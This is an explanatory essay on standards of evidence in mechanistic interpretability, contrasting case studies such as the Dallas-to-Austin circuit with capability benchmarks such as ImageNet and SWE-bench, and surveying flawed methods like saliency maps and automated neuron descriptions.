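# Measuring progress in mechanistic interpretability: benchmarks, standards of evidence and why researchers disagree about them

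## What interpretability researchers claim, and what counts as progress

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns inputs into outputs by studying what happens inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by an automatic training process. Developers design this process but do not write the procedure that the finished network follows, and mostly they do not know what it is. Researchers in this field try to recover that procedure, some from scientific curiosity and some because they hope to predict and correct the behaviour of systems that people depend on.

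*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. This standard is demanding, and the reviewers consider the field far from most of its goals. In the meantime, researchers publish partial explanations of particular behaviours. A researcher who improves on one of these explanations usually can't demonstrate the improvement with a higher score on a shared test, as the developer of a translation system can.

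### One prompt and the vocabulary for explaining it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model from the AI company Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. Both routes produce the same word, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

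Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and every token position it holds a list of numbers, its *activations*. Each layer has two kinds of working part. *Attention heads* move information between positions, so that something about "Dallas" can reach the final "is", where the model must choose its next word. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at a single position. Both kinds add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the total h after layer L is

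h(L) = h(0) + the sum, over layers k = 1 to L, of [attention output(k) + MLP output(k)]

where h(0) is the initial encoding of the text. Since the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what each part contributed to it.

Trying to understand a network by reading its individual numbers, which researchers call neurons, works badly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. A leading hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so they spread each property across many neurons in overlapping patterns. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in this way, often as a direction among its activations. A "Texas" feature would be a pattern that grows stronger when the text is about Texas.

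Many researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* to find features without knowing in advance what to look for. It is a small, separate network with two layers. The first layer turns a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The second is trained to rebuild the original activations from the few nonzero entries. Each entry corresponds to one direction, and the researcher labels it after reading the texts that make it nonzero. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool that imitates what the MLPs compute and has 30 million features.

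A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property, chosen in advance by the researcher, from the network's activations. To train one to predict US states, a researcher collects activations from many prompts about cities and labels each with the correct state. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts or features, with the connections between them, that a researcher believes is responsible for one behaviour. The proposed circuit for the Dallas prompt links features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" to features that promote the word "Austin".

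Researchers define features differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines them as units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not humans have a word for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that a feature's activity predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the model does with it. A direction for Texas that splits into finer directions for its cities could satisfy the second definition but not the first. Anyone counting the features a method has found therefore has to choose between these definitions.

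### Where, what and how

Someone studying the Dallas prompt might claim that the model works out the state in certain middle layers, which is a claim about where a behaviour is computed. They might also claim that a particular direction stands for Texas, which is about what an activation represents, or that the model first finds the state and then looks up its capital, which is about the algorithm the network runs. Each kind of claim needs its own evidence, but papers in the field easily shift from one to another.

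Claims about location usually rest on *activation patching*. Sharkey and colleagues give a simple case. A researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "the capital of France is" and replaces one activation with the stored value. If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the replaced part matters. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the size of this effect as

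IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the prompt, m is a measure of the output (such as the probability of "Paris"), z₁ is the value that part z normally takes, and z₂ is the substitute. The "do" marks a value that the researcher imposes.

The result depends on the pair of prompts. The prompts about France and Italy both have a city as the answer, so this patch cannot reveal which parts carry that fact. Similarly, patching from a prompt about Oakland into the one about Dallas would find parts that carry the city or the state but miss those that represent the request for a capital. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of such methods, ranks interventions and circuit searches as the strongest support for causal claims but also the most resource-intensive, and adds that patching can introduce artefacts of its own. Even a clean result locates the relevant activations without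 showing what they represent.

If a probe names the right state for nearly every city, a classifier can extract that information from the activations, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned the link between city and state itself. Trained on enough activations that encode only "Dallas", it could learn to answer "Texas" even if the model never takes that step. Barez and colleagues therefore count work as mechanistic only if it engages with a model's internals and also supports causal claims through intervention, and an ordinary probe meets only the first condition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of claim about a feature. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while claims near the top require a researcher to alter the feature and measure how behaviour changes.

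The algorithm is harder still to establish, because the evidence has to show the order of the steps and how they combine. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for two-step recall with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the model would need to identify Stevie Wonder first. They examined each step separately and treated it as a sign of two-step reasoning when both occurred together. This is suggestive, but both steps can occur without the second depending on the first.

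Lindsey and colleagues tested the dependence. They first graphed which features influenced which on the Dallas prompt, and fixed the features' labels and groupings before intervening. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features found with the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that answer, so the swap is good evidence that the model looks up a capital from an internal representation of the state.

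This does not show that the model uses only the two-step route, and the same researchers found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it. Their graph also describes a replacement model, which only approximates the original. The graph takes the original's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the attention heads move information where they do. Calling the two-step route "the algorithm" would therefore overstate the evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a case where similar wording overstated a sound result.

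### Between a case study and a reliable account

The Dallas result is persuasive evidence of how the model handles one sentence. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the published cases existence proofs. *Intermediate progress* means measurable steps from such cases toward an account of a large model's reasoning that is reliable enough to act on.

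Several kinds of result would look like progress on the Dallas circuit. Researchers might use the explanation to predict correctly what happens for cities in all fifty states, or which cities the model will get wrong. A second team might find the same "Texas" step with a different method, or someone might find the circuit in a larger model. Raising the share of satisfying graphs from a quarter to a half would also look like progress, but the investigators judge for themselves which graphs are "satisfying", so another laboratory could not compute a comparable figure for its own method.

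Sharkey and colleagues describe interpretability research as a cycle in which researchers break a network into parts, describe what the parts do, and test the descriptions. They say researchers have too often skipped the last step and treated hypotheses as conclusions. The tests they suggest include predicting when a part will be active, building a replacement for it by hand, and trying a method on a network whose workings are already known. In the most demanding test, a method has to compete with other approaches on real tasks that were not chosen by its inventors to make it look good.

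Lindsey and colleagues put less weight on scores and regard qualitative investigation as the best way to judge a method, just as scientists judge a microscope by what they discover with it. This is a reasonable defence of exploratory work, but a weaker basis for choosing between two methods that show different things. People trust a microscope partly because they can test it on objects whose structure they already know, and there are few such objects in large language models. Two of the group, Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson, also contributed to the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which cautions that it does not represent every author's views.

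### An older argument about the word

Disagreement about standards predates most of these techniques. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers routinely called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the term was ill-defined. People wanted interpretability for the sake of trust, causal discovery, fairness, useful information, or reliability when conditions change. Lipton argued that in all these cases, a model's test score left out something that mattered. For example, one model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but using it to decide who needed care would have endangered them. If people want interpretability because existing metrics leave out something important, interpretability itself is likely to be hard to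 measure.

Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model without necessarily revealing its workings. Transparency has three forms. A person may be able to step through the whole computation, each part may have an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure may come with guarantees, such as a proof that it reaches a unique solution. A model can have one form without the others. Linear models are the usual example of interpretable models, but they lack the first form if they have thousands of inputs and the second if their inputs are obscure. The Dallas study aims at the second form, but nobody could step through 30 million features. Lipton argued that every claim of interpretability should give a specific definition, and that anyone offering post-hoc explanations should state an objective and show that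 the explanations meet it. Lipton also warned that a plausible explanation can mislead.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers still judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They defined it as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and proposed three ways to test it.

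- Real people do the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the system's explanations, and the experimenter compares the result with how well explanations written by humans help.
- People do a simplified task. They choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
- No people take part. A formal property, such as how few variables a model uses, stands in for the quality of an explanation.

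The third requires the fewest resources, but Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or property in question. They also asked that the evaluation match the claim, so that researchers who say a method will help doctors test it with doctors or on a closely related task.

Their scheme only partly fits mechanistic claims, because it measures whether an explanation is useful to people, and a mechanistic claim can be easy to understand but false. Someone told that the model reasons through Texas will predict "Austin", and so will someone told that it memorised the sentence. The California swap can distinguish between these explanations, but prediction on ordinary prompts can't. The condition on proxies has held up better. Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that a description with fewer active features is easier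 to understand, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when training optimises strongly for fewer active features.

By 2020 the emphasis had moved from definitions to research practice. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes both earlier papers as responses to a lack of consensus and rigour. It notes that researchers had since repaired or replaced many of the flawed techniques in its case studies, and asks what research habits had let the flaws arise.

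### What the surveys report now

In 2024, Mueller and colleagues found "little unity in the field", with most studies using ad hoc evaluations that made progress difficult to measure. Bereska and Gavves called the field pre-paradigmatic that year, and Lindsey and colleagues used the same word in March 2025. Sharkey and colleagues noted that researchers had not settled which networks everyone should study, as biologists study the fruit fly. Researchers were using GPT-2, an old language model, and a small transformer that does modular addition, but neither had all the properties they wanted, such as low cost, open training data and several copies trained from different random starting points.

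In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still found no widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation. They attribute this partly to researchers using different measures for methods with overlapping uses. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations and how few features they use, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change what a model does) by the change they cause. Researchers can use all three to steer a model's output, but can't tell from the usual scores which does it best. Other problems the survey lists are hand-picked examples, missing comparisons with simpler methods, results that vary with apparently irrelevant choices, and a tendency to reward explanations for being persuasive.

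Barez and colleagues cite several benchmarks, but the field has not agreed on which of them should count. They propose scoring every method on five dimensions, including completeness, stability and causal validity. They offer this as a starting point, conceding that the metrics are not uniquely correct and that the thresholds may lack theoretical grounding. They also leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

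## How benchmarks gave research on AI capabilities shared targets

Researchers who build AI systems for tasks such as transcribing speech or repairing software settle most arguments about progress with a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of problems and a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks follow what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the *common task method*, which *50 Years of Data Science* (Donoho, 2017) describes. An organiser publishes examples with their correct answers, and anyone who enrols can use them to develop a program that predicts answers. A referee then runs each program on examples that the competitors have never seen and reports a score automatically. The hidden examples matter because a program can get a perfect score on the public ones by memorising them.

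### Speech and translation

The method began as a way to win back funders. In the 1960s John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, reviewed American work on machine translation and judged it prone to "glamor and deceit". He thought researchers were in awe of theories of language that did not improve translations. His review nearly ended the field in the United States, and according to Liberman, the federal government funded no research on machine translation or speech recognition between 1975 and 1986.

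Liberman credits the recovery to Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Wayne proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had no stake in any team's success, score every team on the same data. Some speech researchers compared this to being back in first grade. But teams that had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because they could use a quick score to decide which changes to keep. Some groups took part without funding.

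DARPA extended the method to machine translation in the late 1980s and later to fingerprints, text recognition and other problems. NIST also ran TREC, a set of shared evaluations for search technology. NIST quotes Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, crediting the TREC data with revitalising research on information retrieval. Liberman found that error rates in these programmes generally fell by a roughly fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until they approached a limit set by the task and the quality of the data.

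Donoho goes further and argues that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the method systematically. The history fits this claim but can't establish that the method caused the success, because the fields where someone could assemble an answer key may also have been the easier ones.

### ImageNet in 2012

The ImageNet challenge applied the method to photographs every year from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. The organisers released more than a million photographs, each of which people had labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Entrants trained their programs on these photographs, then ran them on a separate set and sent the guesses to a server. The server compared the guesses with labels the organisers kept private. The main score was the top-5 error, the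 share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the program's five guesses.

In 2012 an entry called SuperVision, from the University of Toronto, had an error of 16.4%. The next four teams had errors of 26.2%, 27.0%, 27.1% and 29.6%. The runner-up did slightly worse than the winner of the previous year, although the organisers had changed some of the categories in between. SuperVision, now better known as AlexNet, was a deep neural network, and its rivals used older techniques. (The figure of 15.3% that often appears in histories belongs to a second version, which the team trained on additional images.)

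Sceptics could see that this neural network had won by almost ten points, even if they disliked neural networks or didn't understand how it worked. In 2013 the challenge attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep networks. The winning error rates below come from Russakovsky and colleagues up to 2014 and from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) after that.

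| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person misclassifies about 5% of the same photographs. The organisers retired the classification contest once the winning error rate was less than half that.

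### Software repairs and other work by agents

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark for AI systems that write software, scores a repair by running it, because a programmer can fix a fault in many ways, whereas a photograph in the challenge has only one correct label. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem pairs a real fault report from one of 12 public software projects with the repair that the project's programmers eventually made. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and its changes must pass two sets of tests that it can't see. One set fails on the old code and passes if the fault is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works.

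In 2024 OpenAI paid for a cleaner version of SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified. AI developers soon quoted their scores on it whenever they released a model. The benchmark resembles the common task method, except that the projects and their correct repairs are on the public internet, where developers gather training data, even though the tests are hidden from the model while it works.

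Some evaluations of professional work do not use automatic scoring. In GDPval, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI considers this expensive but increasingly necessary.

### What the method would need from interpretability

In all these cases, someone knew the right answer before any system competed, because people had looked at the photographs and programmers had repaired the faults. No one has such an answer key for the Dallas prompt. The evidence that Claude looks up Texas first comes from the same sort of tool that a benchmark would have to grade.

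*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong without an answer key. In a translation model's training text, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias. If it represents "male", the model is only expressing a gender given in the text. Both labels fit every example in the training data, so the researcher needs other examples to choose between them. Researchers can create answer keys by building small networks to a known design or by training a chosen behaviour into a larger model, but they then have to show that methods that work on these models also work on ordinary ones.

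Scoring also has to be quick enough to repeat after every change. In interpretability, computers can measure how accurately a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations, or how far a patch moves the output. Human judgements, such as whether a graph of features gives a satisfying explanation, take longer.

The harder problem is that the easily computed scores are not the ones people care about. Few researchers doubt that a program with a lower error on unseen photographs is better at recognising them. But a sparse autoencoder could rebuild activations almost perfectly from entries that make no sense to anyone. Predicting the model's behaviour seems a more meaningful target. A prediction score would have to cover inputs nobody has tried, or the effects of changing the model's internals, because anyone can run the model on a given input to see what it does. Even then, a researcher who wants to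 detect deception and one who wants to correct factual mistakes might weight the results differently. MIB, a shared leaderboard from 2025, uses narrower targets.

### Furman's argument about borrowed habits

In 2025 the researcher Zach Furman argued that interpretability researchers should work differently because their field has no shared benchmark score. Most of them learned their habits from capability research, where a team can try many ideas quickly and use weak statistics because bad ideas will eventually score poorly on a public benchmark. Without that check, interpretability researchers who work the same way can go on believing a mistake, and so can their readers.

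Furman cites the history of the field as evidence. Saliency maps (pictures that highlight the parts of an input that seem to have influenced the output), studies of single neurons and sparse autoencoders each attracted great excitement. Furman argues that each then stalled when later work showed that much of the apparent insight was noise, easy to fake, or true only in hand-picked settings. Furman thinks such episodes may be worse than no progress, because researchers spend their time debunking old results instead of building on sound ones. Furman recommends that researchers ask, before they publish, where they could be fooling themselves and what test would reveal it.

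Furman suggests borrowing standards from mature sciences such as physics or neuroscience, but also cites a study in which neuroscientists' usual tools failed to explain a simple microprocessor. Furman admits that the note is "perhaps a bit harsh", since sparse autoencoders may still prove useful. Furman replied to a developer of InterpBench, a set of small networks with known circuits, welcoming such tests but doubting that researchers could trust them enough to relax their other checks.

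The argument would hold even if every one of those techniques turned out to be valuable. Researchers would still have needed years of follow-up work to learn which results to believe, whereas the 2012 ImageNet entrants learned this from a table of scores. A better objection is that Furman makes capability benchmarks sound more reliable than they are.

### Where capability benchmarks go wrong

A benchmark *saturates* when the best systems all score near the maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish them. ImageNet saturated after seven years, and benchmarks now saturate faster. When language models passed 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, researchers wrote a much harder replacement called Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 expert-level questions. Google's Gemini 3 has already scored 48.4% on it, and newer models have since scored higher, according to Live Science's *Acing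 this new AI exam*.

SWE-bench Verified appeared to be saturating in early 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes, for example because they lacked a function with a specific name that the bug report never mentioned. Others checked for features that the report had not requested. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems were therefore flawed, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most 84%.

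The engineers also found *contamination*, meaning that test material had leaked into training data. They had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them used knowledge of a later release of the software. Scores could therefore rise because models programmed better or because they recalled more of the test material.

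OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 longer tasks and keeps some of them private, as the software company Tessl notes. Less than five months later, on July 8, 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks and finding about 30% of them broken, as the software vendor Hyrax reported in *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken* (2026).

Benchmarks can also fail to measure what their names suggest. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. Of the benchmarks that defined this ability, 47.8% used a contested definition. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete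 real-world tasks. WebShop, an agent benchmark in which models carry out real people's shopping requests on a mock website, counts as partly realistic.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, which supports Furman's remark about weak statistics. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers agreed only moderately on how to classify the same paper.

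These failures make Furman's contrast less sharp, but errors in capability benchmarks are still easier to confirm than errors in interpretability benchmarks. An engineer can read and run a repair that a test rejected, and establish that the test was wrong. Someone who suspects that an interpretability score has rejected a correct explanation usually has no comparable way to check.

Even a sound benchmark can hide failures in the way it counts successes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools. If c of the six answers are correct, the two main measures for that question are

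single-try accuracy = c / 6

consistency = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The consistency measure is the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct. A model with one slip in six scores 83% on the first measure and only 33% on the second. The score for a group multiplies the consistency of its four questions, so this single slip limits the whole group to 33%.

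The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 85.8% on the group score. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the group score. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% and 63.0%, so it trailed by 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 points on the group score. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes did. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the results do not describe easy questions in general. The researchers also keep 432 of the questions private to limit contamination.

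Interpretability case studies mostly report something closer to single-try accuracy. Under a group score, the explanation of the Dallas prompt would score zero if it failed for even one rewording of the prompt.

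## Evidence from pictures, top examples and written descriptions

When researchers have no known correct answer to compare an explanation with, they often judge it by inspection. They draw a picture of what influenced a network, list the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, or write a sentence about what the neuron detects, and then ask whether the result makes sense. This takes little effort, and many hypotheses in the field begin this way, but it can mislead. Saliency maps, the first of Furman's examples, are a well-documented case.

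### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

The simplest saliency map uses a gradient. If S(x) is the score that a network gives to one category for the image x, the map is

E(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

so the value at each pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. These maps can look noisy, and researchers invented many refinements. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while it works backwards through the network. Gradient × input multiplies each value by the pixel itself. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the input, but adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

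Developers of these methods often relied on how good the pictures looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the pictures depended on what a network had learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until all the weights were random, and redrew the map at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second copy of the network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. This copy could only memorise the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a map explains how a network connects images with labels, it should look different for the network trained on the true labels and the one trained on shuffled labels.

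Maps made with the plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did those from GradCAM, a method that highlights whole regions of an image. Guided Backpropagation and a variant, Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. A viewer could still see the outline of a junco, a small bird, after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original. A correlation that took account of sign fell to zero almost at once, while one that ignored sign stayed high.

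Adebayo and colleagues explain the failures by comparing the methods to an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked very similar to that of Guided Backpropagation. People expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline, so a method that traces outlines will look right whatever the network computes. Multiplying by the input has a similar effect. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are, and the map takes the shape of the digit.

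Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A method that ignores the weights can't help anyone debug a network, but one that responds to the weights may still describe them badly. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to it. The paper suggests that randomising the weights may just make the gradients noisier, in which case a map could change even if it was never a good explanation.

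The tests are easy to run, and researchers still use them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps and reports how little the maps resemble the originals after randomisation. Other kinds of explanation need the same check. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues cite reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because the analysts had not corrected for running so many statistical tests. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative and to state how uncertain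 it is.

### *Zoom In* and the curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made the best-known case for careful observation in *Zoom In* (2020), a study of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet challenge. They agreed that interpretability had no settled methods or measures, but argued that a young science can begin with close qualitative study of small things, as biology did when microscopes revealed cells. A claim about a few neurons and the weights between them is small enough to check thoroughly, and the check can show that it is false.

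Their main example was a family of neurons that seemed to detect curves, each at its own angle. They gave seven arguments for this reading:

- When a computer adjusted an image to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, it produced curves. Researchers call this technique feature visualisation.
- The photographs that activated the neuron most contained curves at the expected angle.
- The neuron responded to curves that the researchers drew themselves.
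- When they rotated a curve, the response of one neuron faded as the response of the neuron for the next angle grew.
- The weights leading into the neuron combined simpler line detectors in a way that would produce a curve detector.
- Later neurons used its output to build shapes such as circles.
- The researchers set a group of weights by hand, following their own account of the mechanism, and the result behaved much like the original.

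These arguments could fail for different reasons. A feature visualisation might be an artefact of the program that drew it, but a mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to yield a working curve detector. Curves were a favourable example, though, because they are easy to draw and rotate, and it is hard to say what the equivalent of rotation would be for sarcasm. The seven arguments also don't produce a score that another team could try to beat.

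Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested the first argument in an experiment with people, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for one part of a network and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. With feature visualisations as references, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the visualisations did carry information. Accuracy rose to 92% with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. This is the second kind of test proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim, a simplified task for people. It produced a clear ranking, which inspecting the visualisations could not have done, but it covers only the prediction of strong responses.

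### A neuron that changed its meaning with the dataset

Top examples can also mislead, because the concept a neuron seems to represent can depend on which collection of sentences the examples come from. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this in Google's language model BERT, as they report in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They collected the sentences that most activated a neuron in the final layer and looked for a pattern among them, such as a shared topic or a similar length. Many neurons seemed to stand for one simple concept. When the researchers tested the same neurons on a different collection of sentences, the neurons again seemed to stand for simple concepts, but these were unrelated to the first ones.

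*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, lists the three causes that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed. First, each dataset has its own peculiarities, so its sentences cover only part of what the model can represent. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the few sentences that score highest in almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Third, annotators sometimes report patterns that are not there, though the first two causes would operate even if annotators made no mistakes.

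Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish a concept that a direction represents within one dataset from one that it represents everywhere. A researcher can't tell these apart by looking at a single dataset, however many examples it contains. *Zoom In* partly avoided this problem because its researchers drew their own curves and read the weights, and neither method depends on a collection of photographs.

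### Scoring a description automatically

A language model has too many neurons for people to study one by one. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to describe all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2.

1. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to.
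2. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only the description and some other passages, and predicted the activation at each token.
3. A program compared the predictions with the neuron's real activations.

The score was the correlation between the two lists:

score = corr(predicted activations, real activations)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 means the predictions don't track the activations at all. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so a description can still score 1 if its predictions are always double the real activations.

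This gave researchers a kind of benchmark, since anyone could propose a better way of writing descriptions and compute the same score. The results were poor, and just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata later put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. It was unclear whether low scores were due to the neurons, the descriptions or GPT-4's predictions.

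Huang, Geiger and colleagues then applied stricter tests to the same descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They read each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all the strings that fit it and on no others. A neuron described as "days of the week", for example, should activate on "Tuesday" but not on "June". To test whether the neuron had the causal role that the description implied, they swapped its activations between inputs and checked whether the model's output changed accordingly. Even the original method's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons showed little or no causal effect of the kind described. A correlation over passages that include the neuron's strongest activations can be high even when the description is too broad, too narrow, or irrelevant to what the model does next.

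### Goodfire's claim that neurons are readable after all

By then many researchers had stopped studying single neurons and were training sparse autoencoders to find features instead. *Zoom In* had helped persuade them to switch. It described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that he and his colleagues had misread both examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he reports that, in the second example, no later neuron reads the supposed combination of car and dogs. He also says he knows of no other published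 circuit of the same kind.

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. Cammarata compares these figures with the 1.7% from 2023 and with a rating by Anthropic researchers that year, in which the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14. The figures come from different networks and counting rules, so they don't measure how much the field has improved.

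The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron in the essay responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata attributes many such cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If a chain like this counts as one job, few neurons will have two. Cammarata can reply that the chain was observed as the neuron developed, not invented afterwards. Cammarata also warns against relying on the percentage, and says it was included because early reviewers felt "unanchored" without a number.

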